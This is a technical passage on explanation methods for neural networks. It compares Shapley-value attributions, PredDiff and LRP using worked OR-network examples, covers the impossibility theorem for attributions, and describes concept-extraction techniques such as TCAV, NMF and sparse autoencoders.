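*Local Additive Feature Attribution* states that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution, and recommends that researchers report such choices with their results.

### Correlated features

There are two ways to average over the data. The marginal value function keeps the known features and draws the others from the data without regard to the known ones:

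v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The conditional value function draws the others from cases that match the known features:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

If the features are independent, the two functions are equal. If not, they can give different scores. For example, a model might copy its first bit, f(x, y) = x, on data in which y agrees with x 90% of the time. At (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above its mean. With the marginal function, x gets all 0.5 and y gets 0. With the conditional function, learning that y = 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, so y gets 0.2 and x gets 0.3.

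*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a dispute over whether a feature that the model ignores, like y, should get a score. One side wants to detect proxies, as when a lender's model never sees applicants' race but uses a postcode that predicts it. The other side finds it paradoxical to credit such a feature. Marginal Shapley values better describe what the model computes, since changing y alone never changes the output, but an auditor looking for proxies needs conditional ones.

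Both have drawbacks. The marginal function mixes values from different cases, so it creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose third column is the product of the first two. If a row contains 2, 3 and 6, replacing the 6 with a value from another row might give 2, 3 and −1, which no real row could contain. The model learned nothing about such rows, but its outputs for them affect the explanation. They also describe an attack in which other researchers built models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs, so that the explanations looked fair.

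The conditional function avoids impossible rows but makes the scores depend on which columns we count as features. Suppose we add an exact copy of y to the OR example. At (1, 1), the first feature added still contributes 1/4 and the others nothing, so each of the three gets 1/12. The copy contains no new information, yet the score of x falls from 1/8 to 1/12, and y and its copy together get 1/6. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore reach different results.

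One proposed remedy averages only over orders in which causes arrive before their effects. If we know that the copy comes from y, the copy gets 0. But y now arrives first in two of the three remaining orders, so with equal weight on each order y gets 1/6 and x stays at 1/12. Restoring the old scores of 1/8 would require making the copy arrive last. The remedy also requires causal knowledge that we can't get from the model, and it violates the symmetry axiom.

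### What the calculation costs

An exact calculation needs v(S) for all 2^d coalitions, which is about a thousand for 10 features and a million for 20. The simplest approximation samples random orders, adds the features one by one and averages the changes. Within each order the changes add up to v(all features) − v(∅), so completeness holds for any number of sampled orders. Accuracy improves slowly, though. For OR at (1, 1), each order gives x either 1/4 or 0, so the average of 100 orders has a standard error of 0.0125, a tenth of the true value.

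KernelSHAP, by Lundberg and Lee, replaces this with a weighted regression. It fits a linear function φ_0 + Σ φ_i z_i to the payoffs, where z_i is 1 if feature i is in the coalition and 0 otherwise. A coalition of s features has the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With 10 features, a single feature has weight 0.1 and a coalition of five about 0.0014, or 70 times less. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the fit must match those two exactly. Lundberg and Lee prove that the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. For OR at (1, 0), the fit must have φ_0 = 3/4 and φ_x + φ_y = 1/4, while coming as close as possible to v({x}) = 1 and v({y}) = 1/2. The best fit overshoots both by 1/8, which again gives 3/8 and −1/8.

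With every coalition included, the regression still takes on the order of 2^d + d³ steps, so users sample coalitions. According to Lundberg and Lee, this needs fewer model evaluations than sampling orders for similar accuracy. The number can still be large. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) used 500 sampled coalitions and 100 training examples as replacements, or 50,000 evaluations for one explanation of a small table. LRP takes about as long as computing one gradient.

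Shapley values are easier to compute for some models. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for decision trees, which put an input through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf with a prediction. TreeSHAP estimates the conditional payoffs from the proportion of matching training examples in each leaf, so it needs no sampling.

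The name SHAP can mislead because it covers methods that use different functions. As Kumar and colleagues explain, Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional function, but KernelSHAP assumes that features are independent and so in effect computes the marginal one. The original TreeSHAP approximates the conditional function, and a later version uses the marginal one. Even the original assigns zero to a feature that the trees never use, however well that feature predicts the others, because the trees contain no information about it.

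For other models, the conditional function requires an estimate for every coalition. *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP* (Richman and Wüthrich, 2023) trains one additional network to produce all of these estimates. During training, each feature is hidden with probability 1/2, and the network learns to predict the original model's output from the remaining features. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the conditional mean, which is the payoff needed. The training also includes inputs with every feature visible and inputs with every feature hidden, so that v(all features) and v(∅) are accurate. The accuracy of the resulting scores depends on the accuracy of the second network's estimates. The paper applies the method to a French motor insurance dataset with 678,007 rows.

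### Why images need patches

A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so the number of coalitions has more than 15,000 digits. Bilodeau and colleagues couldn't approximate Shapley values accurately with so many players, so for images they followed the common practice of blocking out groups of pixels. Vision transformers already divide an image into square patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the photograph has 196 players, which is still far too many for an exact calculation but manageable with sampling.

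Patches also help because removing a single pixel rarely changes a prediction much, since its neighbours contain nearly the same information. But patches make the map coarser. If an ear and a piece of the background lie in the same patch, they share one score. Because the patches are the players, changing them can also change the explanation.

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, reduce the computation by substituting a different game. They multiply a transformer's attention weights by the positive part of the logit's gradients, average the results over all layers, and compute the payoffs from the averages instead of running the model on each coalition. They acknowledge that the scores are faithful to the original model only as far as the substitute game is.

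In their first version, v(S) is the sum of one number per patch or word. Each patch adds the same number in every order, so that number is its Shapley value. The explanation therefore comes entirely from the attention weights and gradients, and the averaging changes nothing. Another version uses pairs of patches, so the averaging affects the result.

### What the axioms guarantee

Kumar and colleagues' main mathematical objection is to additivity. Completeness, symmetry and the dummy axiom are easy to defend as rules of fair division. Additivity concerns the sum of two games, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without additivity, other divisions would satisfy the remaining conditions, including one that gives the same score to every feature with any influence.

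Their example is a model that multiplies its features, which are independent and have mean 0. If any feature is missing, the average output is 0, so the output changes only when the last feature is added. Every feature then gets an equal share, whatever its value. For the input (10, 0.1), the output is 1 and both features get 1/2. This seems reasonable for describing what happens when a feature is missing, because the product needs both. But it is useless to someone who wants to know which feature to change, since adding 0.1 to the first raises the output by 0.01, while adding 0.1 to the second raises it by 1.

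The same problem can arise with one feature. Kumar and colleagues consider f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1 the output is 2, its maximum, and the average output is 0, so the Shapley value is 2. Someone who increased x because the score is positive would lower the output. The score measures the difference between the output and the average, which may not be the comparison anyone wants. In the OR example the average is 3/4, which the network doesn't output for any pair of bits.

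Other critics compare Shapley values with logical explanations, in which a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. At (1, 0), x = 1 alone guarantees an output of 1, so y is irrelevant, yet y has a Shapley value of −1/8. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that irrelevant features can have nonzero Shapley values and relevant features can have a Shapley value of 0. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that these mismatches occur because Shapley values average over coalitions that should be excluded.

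These results show that a Shapley value does not test whether the prediction needed a feature. "Refutation" is too strong a word for the OR case, where −1/8 correctly reflects that learning y = 0 lowers the expected output if x is still unknown. The proofs also show that bad cases exist, but not how common they are in trained models, which *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves to later research.

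### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether someone who sees only the attribution can work out how the model behaves near the input. That person might want to know whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score, or whether a slight change to a watermark on an X-ray would change the output at all.

Their theorem covers attributions that are complete and linear. Linear means here that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP qualifies, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one. The theorem has two further conditions:

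- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the reference data include values outside the neighbourhood in question. One training example outside can be enough.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, no test that uses only the attribution can guarantee a better combination of sensitivity and specificity than random guessing. Sensitivity is the test's rate of correct answers when the behaviour is present, and specificity is its rate when the behaviour is absent, each for the model on which that rate is lowest. The two add up to at most 100% for any such test, and a coin flip reaches that total with 50% on each.

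A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and its current value is 0.1. By completeness, its score is the output at 0.1 minus the average output. The model f(t) = t has average 0, so the score is 0.1. The model f(t) = −t − 0.62t² outputs about −0.11 at 0.1 and −0.21 on average, so its score is also about 0.1, even though near 0.1 its output falls as t increases, while the first model's rises. In general, we can keep a model fixed near the input and change it elsewhere to give the average, and therefore the score, any value. Linearity extends the argument to models with several features.

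This result covers only the worst case, and attributions might still work for the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues add two kinds of evidence. They prove that, for a family of simple polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution is wrong for the local trend 25% to 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and used the attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. On the tabular datasets, plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better.

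The experiments on tabular data are more informative than those on images. The image task was to predict the effect of changing one pixel, and every method, including the gradient, was close to chance. Few people use a heatmap for that purpose, and the results provide little evidence about whether removing a whole high-scoring patch affects the prediction.

The theorem also doesn't extend to linear models, whose attributions do reveal their behaviour. For sufficiently small changes, the gradient is provably reliable, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still fail because they depend on distant reference data. LRP's basic rule falls outside the theorem because gradient times input doesn't use a reference distribution and so isn't complete in the required sense. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable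 conditions at once, which is much broader than what Bilodeau and colleagues prove.

The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from learning how a model behaves near an input. One can change the feature, run the model again and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten features and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 such runs detect sensitivity to a 5% change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That is fewer runs than their KernelSHAP settings required for a single explanation.

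## What does PredDiff compute, and how far do the three methods agree?

PredDiff measures how much a prediction changes when one feature becomes unknown and all the others keep their values. A Shapley value averages this comparison with many others. PredDiff therefore needs much less computation, but it can miss features that duplicate each other.

### From tables to photographs

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko introduced PredDiff in 2008. As *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks* (Seo, Oh and Oh, 2018) describes it, the method runs the classifier on the original case, replaces a feature with each of its possible values in turn, averages the resulting probabilities and compares the average with the original prediction.

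Suppose a bank's classifier gives a homeowner an 80% probability of repaying a loan, and would give her 60% if she rented. If 40% of all applicants own their homes, the weighted average is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 60% = 68%, so owning a home raised the prediction by 12 percentage points. But if 90% of applicants with her income and age own their homes, using that frequency gives an average of 78% and a difference of 2 points. In principle, the weights should depend on the applicant's other features, as in the second calculation. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko used the overall frequencies as an approximation, because the conditional ones are usually impossible to calculate.

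That approximation works badly for photographs, where the neighbours of a pixel largely determine its value. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017), Zintgraf and colleagues therefore remove small square patches instead of single pixels, and draw the replacement for each patch from a distribution that depends on the ring of pixels around it. The network classifies each altered image, and the average of its predictions over the draws gives the prediction without the patch. Because the patches overlap, a pixel's final score is the average over all the patches that contain it. The score is positive if removing the pixels lowers the network's confidence in the class, and negative if it raises it.

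*A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, shows how these signs can differ between networks. For one photograph of a penguin, the head counted as evidence for the class in VGG and against it in AlexNet. When GoogLeNet classified a tabby cat, the ear counted strongly in favour and large parts of the face counted against. The paper also reports that conditional sampling gives sharper maps than sampling that ignores the surrounding pixels, although sharper maps aren't necessarily more accurate.

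This version was slow. According to Seo and colleagues, it took 70 minutes on a graphics processor to explain one image of 256 by 256 pixels, because ten draws at each pixel position require 655,360 runs of the network. They reduced this to 62 runs, or about 5 seconds, by removing whole regions at five levels of detail. They used a different network, so the times aren't strictly comparable. In one photograph of two dogs, erasing the Samoyed lowered the probability of "Samoyed" from 70.63% to 0.01%, while erasing the other dog had little effect. But the faster version fills each region only once, with colours like those of the background, so it no longer averages over plausible replacements. It also discards negative differences.

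*PredDiff* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2021) works out the theory behind the method and adds a way to measure interactions between features. The same researchers later proposed the concept-based method MCD.

### The calculation

If the model predicts a quantity, such as a price, the PredDiff score of feature i is

f(x) − E[ f(x_rest, X_i) | X_rest = x_rest ]

where x_rest contains the actual values of all the other features. The imputer, the procedure that fills in removed features, draws a number of values for feature i that fit the others. The model runs once for each draw, and we subtract the average output from the original output. The variation between draws also provides error bars for the score at no extra cost.

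For a classifier, Blücher and colleagues compare logarithms of probabilities:

log₂ p(class | x) − log₂ E[ p(class | x_rest, X_i) | X_rest = x_rest ]

The result is in bits. A score of 1 means that knowing the feature doubled the probability of the class, and a score of −1 means that it halved it. The average has to come before the logarithm. If the classifier's probabilities are correct, their average is the probability of the class given only the other features, but an average of their logarithms has no such meaning.

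PredDiff uses logarithms because independent pieces of evidence multiply probabilities. Suppose a class has a probability of 10%. One clue doubles this and another triples it, and the clues are independent of each other both within the class and overall. With both clues, the probability is 60%. Removing the first clue lowers it by 30 percentage points, to 30%. If the second clue is already missing, removing the first lowers the probability by only 10 points, from 20% to 10%. The raw difference makes the clues appear to interact, although they don't. The logarithmic difference is 1 bit in both cases. Blücher and colleagues show that raw probabilities and log-odds (the logarithm of p divided by 1 − p) can both make independent clues appear to interact.

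Logarithms also have disadvantages. A fall from 0.1% to 0.01% gets the same score as a fall from 80% to 8%, though the first would rarely matter. A probability of zero has no logarithm, so Blücher and colleagues replace p by (pM + 1)/(M + K), where M is the number of training examples and K the number of classes. With 60,000 examples and ten classes, zero becomes 1/60,010. The interpretation in bits also requires a calibrated classifier, one that is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%. Many networks are overconfident, so Blücher and colleagues first rescale the logits by a single constant.

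### One term of the Shapley sum

For a predicted quantity, PredDiff's score for feature i is v(all features) − v(all features except i), where v is the conditional value function from the previous section. This is the last term of the Shapley sum, the change in the payoff when feature i is added after all the others. Its weight in the Shapley value is 1/d, where d is the number of features, which is 50% for two features and about 0.5% for 196 image patches. The logarithmic version corresponds to the same term if v is the logarithm of the averaged probability.

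We can make the relation more precise with the amounts m(T) from the previous section, which a coalition earns only if it contains the whole group T. Removing feature i from the full set therefore loses the amount of every group that i belongs to:

PredDiff score of i = Σ m(T), over all groups T that contain i

Shapley value of i = Σ m(T)/|T|, over the same groups

PredDiff gives each member of a group the group's whole amount, whereas the Shapley value divides it equally among the members. For OR at (1, 0), the amounts for x, y and the pair are 1/4, −1/4 and 1/4, so the PredDiff scores are 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 for x and −1/4 + 1/4 = 0 for y. The two methods agree if the amount for every group of two or more features is zero. Fumagalli and colleagues order explanation methods by how they treat interactions, from pure effects, which leave them out, through partial effects to full effects.

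Occlusion, which covers or removes part of the input, is even simpler than PredDiff. In the classification by Covert and colleagues, PredDiff differs from occlusion only in how it removes features, and from SHAP only in how it summarises the results. Occlusion inserts a single replacement, usually zero, while PredDiff averages over many. At (1, 0) in the OR example, occlusion replaces x with 0, which changes the output by 1. PredDiff also replaces x with 1, which changes nothing, and averages the two results to get 1/2. Blücher and colleagues call occlusion a one-shot approximation of PredDiff, and warn that PredDiff's theory doesn't cover such shortcuts. A black square, for instance, might never appear at that place in a real photograph.

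### When both bits are 1

At (1, 1), the OR network's output stays at 1 whichever bit we remove, so PredDiff gives 0 to both.

In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) considered this a serious error in the method, which Kononenko had helped to invent two years earlier. Someone who knows logic can tell that "1 OR 1" gives 1 even when either input is hidden, so each input seems irrelevant and nothing is left to explain the answer. They argued that this happens whenever features are redundant, and that avoiding it requires looking at all subsets of the features. They proposed using Shapley values instead, which give each input 1/8.

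Blücher and colleagues reply that the scores of single features are only part of the explanation. They call the score of one feature its main effect and define the joint effect of two features as

(change when both are removed) − (main effect of the first) − (main effect of the second)

For OR, this gives the following values.

| Input | Main effect of x | Main effect of y | Joint effect | Total |
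|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| (1, 0) | 1/2 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| (0, 0) | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 |

Once we include the joint effects, the total is always the output minus its mean of 3/4, so completeness holds. At (1, 1), neither bit matters alone but the two matter together, and the joint effect of 1/4 correctly reflects this.

In the previous section the pair had an amount of −1/4 at (1, 1), and Štrumbelj and Kononenko also report an interaction of −1/4. PredDiff gives the opposite sign because it starts with the full input and removes features, while they start with no features and add them. Blücher and colleagues can reproduce the results of adding features with shielded effects, which measure the effect of one feature while the other is unknown. At (1, 1), the shielded main effects are 1/4 each and the shielded joint effect is −1/4. So the same redundancy can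 appear as a positive or a negative interaction, depending on the starting point. Blücher and colleagues also show that OR, AND and exclusive or have the same shielded joint effects up to a constant factor, so a joint effect doesn't identify the rule that produced it.

The reply is mathematically correct. A score of 0 means only that the prediction stays the same without this one feature, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko were wrong to conclude from it that the feature is irrelevant. But someone who sees only a heatmap will probably make the same mistake, and a heatmap can't show joint effects.

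The problem gets worse with more redundancy. Take an OR of three fair bits, all equal to 1. Removing one or two bits changes nothing, so all main effects and all joint effects of pairs are 0. The entire difference of 1/8 between the output and its mean belongs to the three bits together, and a user who stops at pairs would miss it. With d redundant features, only the joint effect of all d is nonzero. Blücher and colleagues consider the option to stop at pairs an advantage of PredDiff, since calculating every joint effect takes about 2^d terms and the higher ones are numerically unreliable.

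Joint effects were more informative in the experiments with images. For a handwritten 5, the most relevant region was a characteristic blank space, and its strongest joint effect was with the corner of the stroke enclosing it. In five photographs of birds, the largest joint effects were between regions that were also important individually, while randomly chosen regions hardly interacted. These photographs show that such effects exist in an image classifier, but five are too few to establish how common the effects are.

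### What fills the gap

PredDiff scores depend on the imputer. The simplest one that Blücher and colleagues use copies the missing part from a randomly chosen training example. Another gives more weight to training examples that resemble the one being explained. For the digits, they trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, to fill the gap to match the rest of the digit. For the birds, they painted the whole region with a single colour that occurs in the photograph. They classify this last imputer as conditional, but it uses only the photograph's colours. A wing with a uniformly grey patch is still an unusual image, and the network being explained might respond to the patch itself.

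On the digits, the heatmaps made with random training examples and with the autoencoder looked very similar, but the joint effects were sparser and more pronounced with the autoencoder. On the birds, random training examples gave maps that were less concentrated on the bird. Blücher and colleagues made these comparisons by eye and left a systematic study of imputers to later work.

Shapley values also need an imputer, but it usually has to fill in much more of the image. If we divide a photograph into about 50 regions, PredDiff replaces one at a time, or 2% of the picture. A typical Shapley coalition leaves out half of the regions, and the imputer must replace them all. Blücher and colleagues show pictures in which their imputer has replaced 25%, 50% and 75% of the regions, and argue that a network's outputs for such images are unreliable. This is a good reason to prefer PredDiff for images,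 unless redundancy is the main concern.

A better imputer can also give important features low scores. For example, suppose the model from the previous section, which copies x and ignores y, receives bits that agree 90% of the time. At (1, 1), a conditional imputer given y = 1 fills in x = 1 in 90% of its draws, so the average output without x is 0.9 and x gets a score of only 0.1. If the bits always agree, the imputer always fills in the correct x and the score is 0.

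| Method and imputer at (1, 1) | Bits agree 90% of the time | Bits always agree |
|---|---|---|
| PredDiff, conditional | 0.1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values, conditional | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| PredDiff, marginal | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Shapley values, marginal | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |

When x and y are perfectly correlated (last column), conditional Shapley values split the credit evenly between them, even though the model uses only x, and conditional PredDiff gives both a score of 0. Blücher and colleagues consider PredDiff more reliable here because it never gives a nonzero score to a feature that the model doesn't use. That is correct, but PredDiff can also give a score of 0 to a feature that the model does use, as it does here with x. A nonzero PredDiff score is therefore good evidence that the model uses a feature, but a score of 0 is weak evidence that it doesn't.

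For this model, changing the imputer makes a larger difference than changing the method. With the marginal imputer, which ignores y when it fills in x, PredDiff and Shapley values agree exactly. In the OR example, changing the imputer makes no difference because the bits are independent, so the disagreement at (1, 1) comes entirely from how the methods combine the changes. Someone who finds that two heatmaps differ should first check whether both were computed with the same imputer.

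The same effect occurs in photographs. A small patch of fur surrounded by fur is easy to reconstruct, so it gets a low score even if the network relies on fur. Larger patches are harder to reconstruct and tend to get higher scores.

### The cost, and what it buys

PredDiff runs the model once per draw for each feature we want to examine. Examining 5 regions of a photograph with 200 draws each takes 1,000 runs, however many other regions there are. KernelSHAP fits the scores of all features together, so skipping some features doesn't save work. The saving with PredDiff is larger for interactions. Fifty regions form 1,225 pairs, but we can choose the most relevant region and calculate only its joint effects with the other 49. Blücher and colleagues did this for the digits.

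They also tested how quickly the scores settle. For 50 handwritten digits, they calculated accurate heatmaps with 1,200 model runs per score and compared them with heatmaps made with fewer runs. PredDiff came close to its accurate heatmap within 50 runs, whereas sampled Shapley values were still noisy at 600. The test compares each method only with its own results, as they acknowledge, so a method that gave every region the same score would settle immediately.

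A second test used a model whose relevant features were known. The model was the sum of the squares of 10 features and the products of 20 pairs of them, and it didn't use 15 further features. The features had a correlation of 0.3. Blücher and colleagues measured how well the scores separated the used features from the unused ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | PredDiff, 10 runs | PredDiff, 600 runs | Shapley, 10 runs | Shapley, 600 runs |
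|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the used features | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.567 | 0.801 |
| Finding the interacting pairs | 0.726 | 0.717 | 0.496 | 0.564 |

PredDiff did better throughout, and ten runs were nearly as good as 600. But the test suits PredDiff, because a sum of squares and products has none of the redundancy found in OR, where any one of several features is sufficient. A model built from ORs, already suggested in the 2010 criticism, would have been a harder test.

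### Where the three methods agree

For a linear model with independent features, PredDiff and Shapley values both give feature i the score w_i (x_i − mean of x_i), where w_i is the feature's weight. LRP's basic rule gives w_i x_i. The scores differ only because LRP compares the input with zero instead of the mean, so all three methods agree if every feature has a mean of 0.

The three methods can give different results once features interact. Take the product of two features from the previous section, at the input (10, 0.1). PredDiff gives the whole output of 1 to each feature, with a joint effect of −1, whereas the Shapley values are 1/2 each. Gradient times input, the counterpart of LRP's basic rule, also gives 1 to each if we apply it directly to the product. PredDiff's main effects count the contribution twice when both features are necessary, and not at all when either is sufficient.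 In an early version of their paper, Blücher and colleagues called the lack of completeness an asset for complex models. The later version emphasises that joint effects restore completeness. That position is easier to defend, because a reader who sees two scores of 1 beside an output of 1 needs to know that they overlap.

On the OR network, LRP's basic rule gives the same scores as occlusion with zeros. On handwritten digits whose blank pixels have the value 0, neither method could mark the blank space in the 5 as relevant. PredDiff can, because its imputer might fill that space with ink.

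On real data, PredDiff and Shapley values often give similar results. Blücher and colleagues found that heatmaps of randomly chosen digits generally agreed when both methods used the same imputer, and that PredDiff's joint effects partly made up for the differences. They also predicted mortality risk from 79 features in a health survey of 14,407 people. The three most important features were the same as in an earlier TreeSHAP analysis, though sex and systolic blood pressure were in the opposite order. The heatmap comparison was visual and the models were fairly simple, so this is only moderate evidence of agreement. LRP maps can look quite different from PredDiff's. Seo and colleagues compared the two on GoogLeNet and describe the LRP maps as clouds of points and the PredDiff maps as blobs.

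| | LRP | Shapley values | PredDiff (main effects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y at (1, 0) | 1 and 0 (slightly less for x with epsilon) | 3/8 and −1/8 | 1/2 and 0 |
| x and y at (1, 1) | from 0 and 0 to 1/2 and 1/2, depending on the rule | 1/8 and 1/8 | 0 and 0 |
| x and y at (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | −3/8 and −3/8 | −1/2 and −1/2 |
| Question answered | How does the logit divide among the inputs when we pass it back through the layers? | How much does the feature add on average, over all orders of arrival? | How much does the prediction change if only this feature is unknown? |
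| Access needed | weights and activations | outputs, and an imputer | outputs, and an imputer |
| Completeness | yes, except for what biases and ε absorb | yes | only after adding all joint effects |
| Cost | about one gradient | 2^d coalitions, or many samples | features examined × draws |
| Main weakness | depends on the rule and on how the network computes its function | depends on the value function, and needs inputs with many features missing | gives redundant features scores near zero |

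How much a concept-based explanation adds therefore depends on which PredDiff scores we compare it with. Suppose we treat the right-hand unit of the OR network as a concept called "both on". At (1, 1), an explanation that reports this concept is more informative than two PredDiff scores of 0. It adds less if we already have PredDiff's joint effect of 1/4, which shows that the bits matter together. Photographs contain a lot of redundancy, such as two eyes or four wheels, so a concept method could outperform PredDiff's main effects just by grouping all the wheels. A fairer baseline would be PredDiff with all the wheels removed at once, which is possible because PredDiff can score any set of regions as a single feature.

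## How are concepts found, and why is scoring them also attribution?

In the OR network we know what each hidden unit represents, because there are only two of them and we have the formula. A hidden layer of an image network can have thousands of units, and a pattern such as "fur" may correspond to one of them or to a combination. A concept method therefore has to find its concepts before it can score them. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, treat these as separate steps and show that the second uses the same attribution techniques as heatmaps. (Thomas Fel is also the first author of *CRAFT*.)

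### Concepts that a user defines

To define "striped" for TCAV, the user collects photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs. Kim and colleagues ran some experiments with only 30 images from a search engine. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations that the two sets produce in a chosen layer of the network. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

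This direction represents whatever distinguishes the chosen photographs from the random ones, which may not be what the user meant. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs wear suits. The classifier also returns a direction even when the "concept" is just another set of random images. Kim and colleagues therefore train it repeatedly, typically 500 times, against different random photographs, and accept the concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5, the value expected by chance.

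The direction is less reliable when it is found from few examples. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, trained one network to use a concept and another to ignore it, then measured the gap between the concept's scores in the two networks. When they cut the number of examples per unit from 30 to 0.1, the gap shrank from 45% to 15%. They attribute this to having many units and few examples, which lets many different directions represent the same concept.

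### Concepts from the activations themselves

Other methods need no labelled examples. ACE cuts the images of one class into segments of several sizes, runs the segments through the network and clusters their activations with k-means. The centre of each cluster becomes a concept. Fel and colleagues warn that using segments could bias the explanations.

ICE and CRAFT use non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). They collect the activations in a matrix A with one row per image or crop and one column per unit, and look for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

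A ≈ U Vᵀ

Each column of V is a concept direction, and each row of U lists how much of every concept one image contains. Since neither matrix can have negative entries, concepts can only add to each other, which favours parts such as an ear or a wheel. ICE factorises the activations at each position in the image, so it can locate a concept. CRAFT averages the activations over positions first, so a concept's coefficient doesn't depend on where the concept appears in the image.

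Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) treats each channel, the output of one pattern detector at all positions, as a concept. To find out what a channel represents, Achtibat and colleagues look for the images in which it received the most relevance for a class, rather than those that activate it most strongly. For one channel of VGG-16 and the class "dog", these images show fur. Achtibat and colleagues accept that several channels may encode a concept together. MCD goes further and treats a whole subspace as one concept, so the concept can vary in more than one direction.

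For language models, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts a hidden layer's activations into a long list of coefficients, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Each coefficient multiplies one direction, as in NMF, and one common version allows at most K nonzero coefficients for any input. The list can be longer than the number of units, which matters if the model stores more patterns than it has units by using overlapping directions, known as superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken and colleagues, 2023) applied the technique to a language model, and Fel and colleagues cite it for the suggestion that such long lists could separate overlapping patterns. People still have to name each direction, usually by reading passages in which its coefficient is high. The approach is a form of dictionary learning, which *Contrastive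 Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) still describes as the typical framework for automatically extracted concepts.

### One equation with many solutions

Fel and colleagues describe the automatic methods as all minimising the squared difference between A and U Vᵀ, and differing only in the restrictions they place on U and V. CRP fits the same scheme if V is the identity matrix, which makes every unit its own direction and the reconstruction exact. TCAV doesn't fit, because its directions don't have to reconstruct the activations.

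Fel and colleagues compared three of these restrictions in the penultimate layer of several networks, using images from ten ImageNet classes. Some concept methods use principal component analysis (PCA), an older technique, in place of NMF. The table gives the results for ResNet50. Instability is how much the directions change when the method runs on different subsets of the images.

| Technique | Restriction | Reconstruction error | Share of coefficients equal to zero | Instability |
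|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means (ACE) | one concept per image or segment | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| PCA | directions at right angles | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF (ICE, CRAFT) | no negative entries | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

They prefer NMF as a compromise. K-means can't describe an image that contains two concepts, and PCA can produce negative activations, which are impossible after a ReLU. PCA can also miss a pattern that every image of the class shares, such as a dog's head in photographs of dogs, because it finds directions in which the images vary. Even PCA, which gives the best possible reconstruction for a given number of directions, has an error of 0.54, so most of NMF's error comes from using so few concepts. Whatever those concepts leave out can still affect the prediction.

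Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't determine the concepts. Over its four possible inputs, the OR network has the hidden activations (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). We can take the two units as the concepts "number of bits on" and "both on". We can also use the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), since (2, 1) = 1 · (1, 0) + 1 · (1, 1). The coefficients then stand for "at least one on" and "both on". Both factorisations are exact and non-negative, and they have the same number of nonzero coefficients.

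The output is the left-hand unit minus the right-hand unit, so at (1, 1) the first pair of concepts contributes 2 and −1, and the second pair 1 and 0. "Both on" has the same coefficient in both factorisations for every input, yet it lowers the output in one and has no effect in the other. This disagreement arises before anyone has chosen an attribution method.

### The attribution method inside each score

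A concept can help to reconstruct the activations without affecting the prediction. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass, which may be common in photographs of St Bernards although the network doesn't need it to recognise the breed. To score concepts, they write the logit as a function of the coefficients:

logit = g(u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …)

where v_i is the direction of concept i, u_i its coefficient in the image, and g the part of the network above the chosen layer. The coefficients now play the role that pixels play in a heatmap, and we can apply any attribution method to g.

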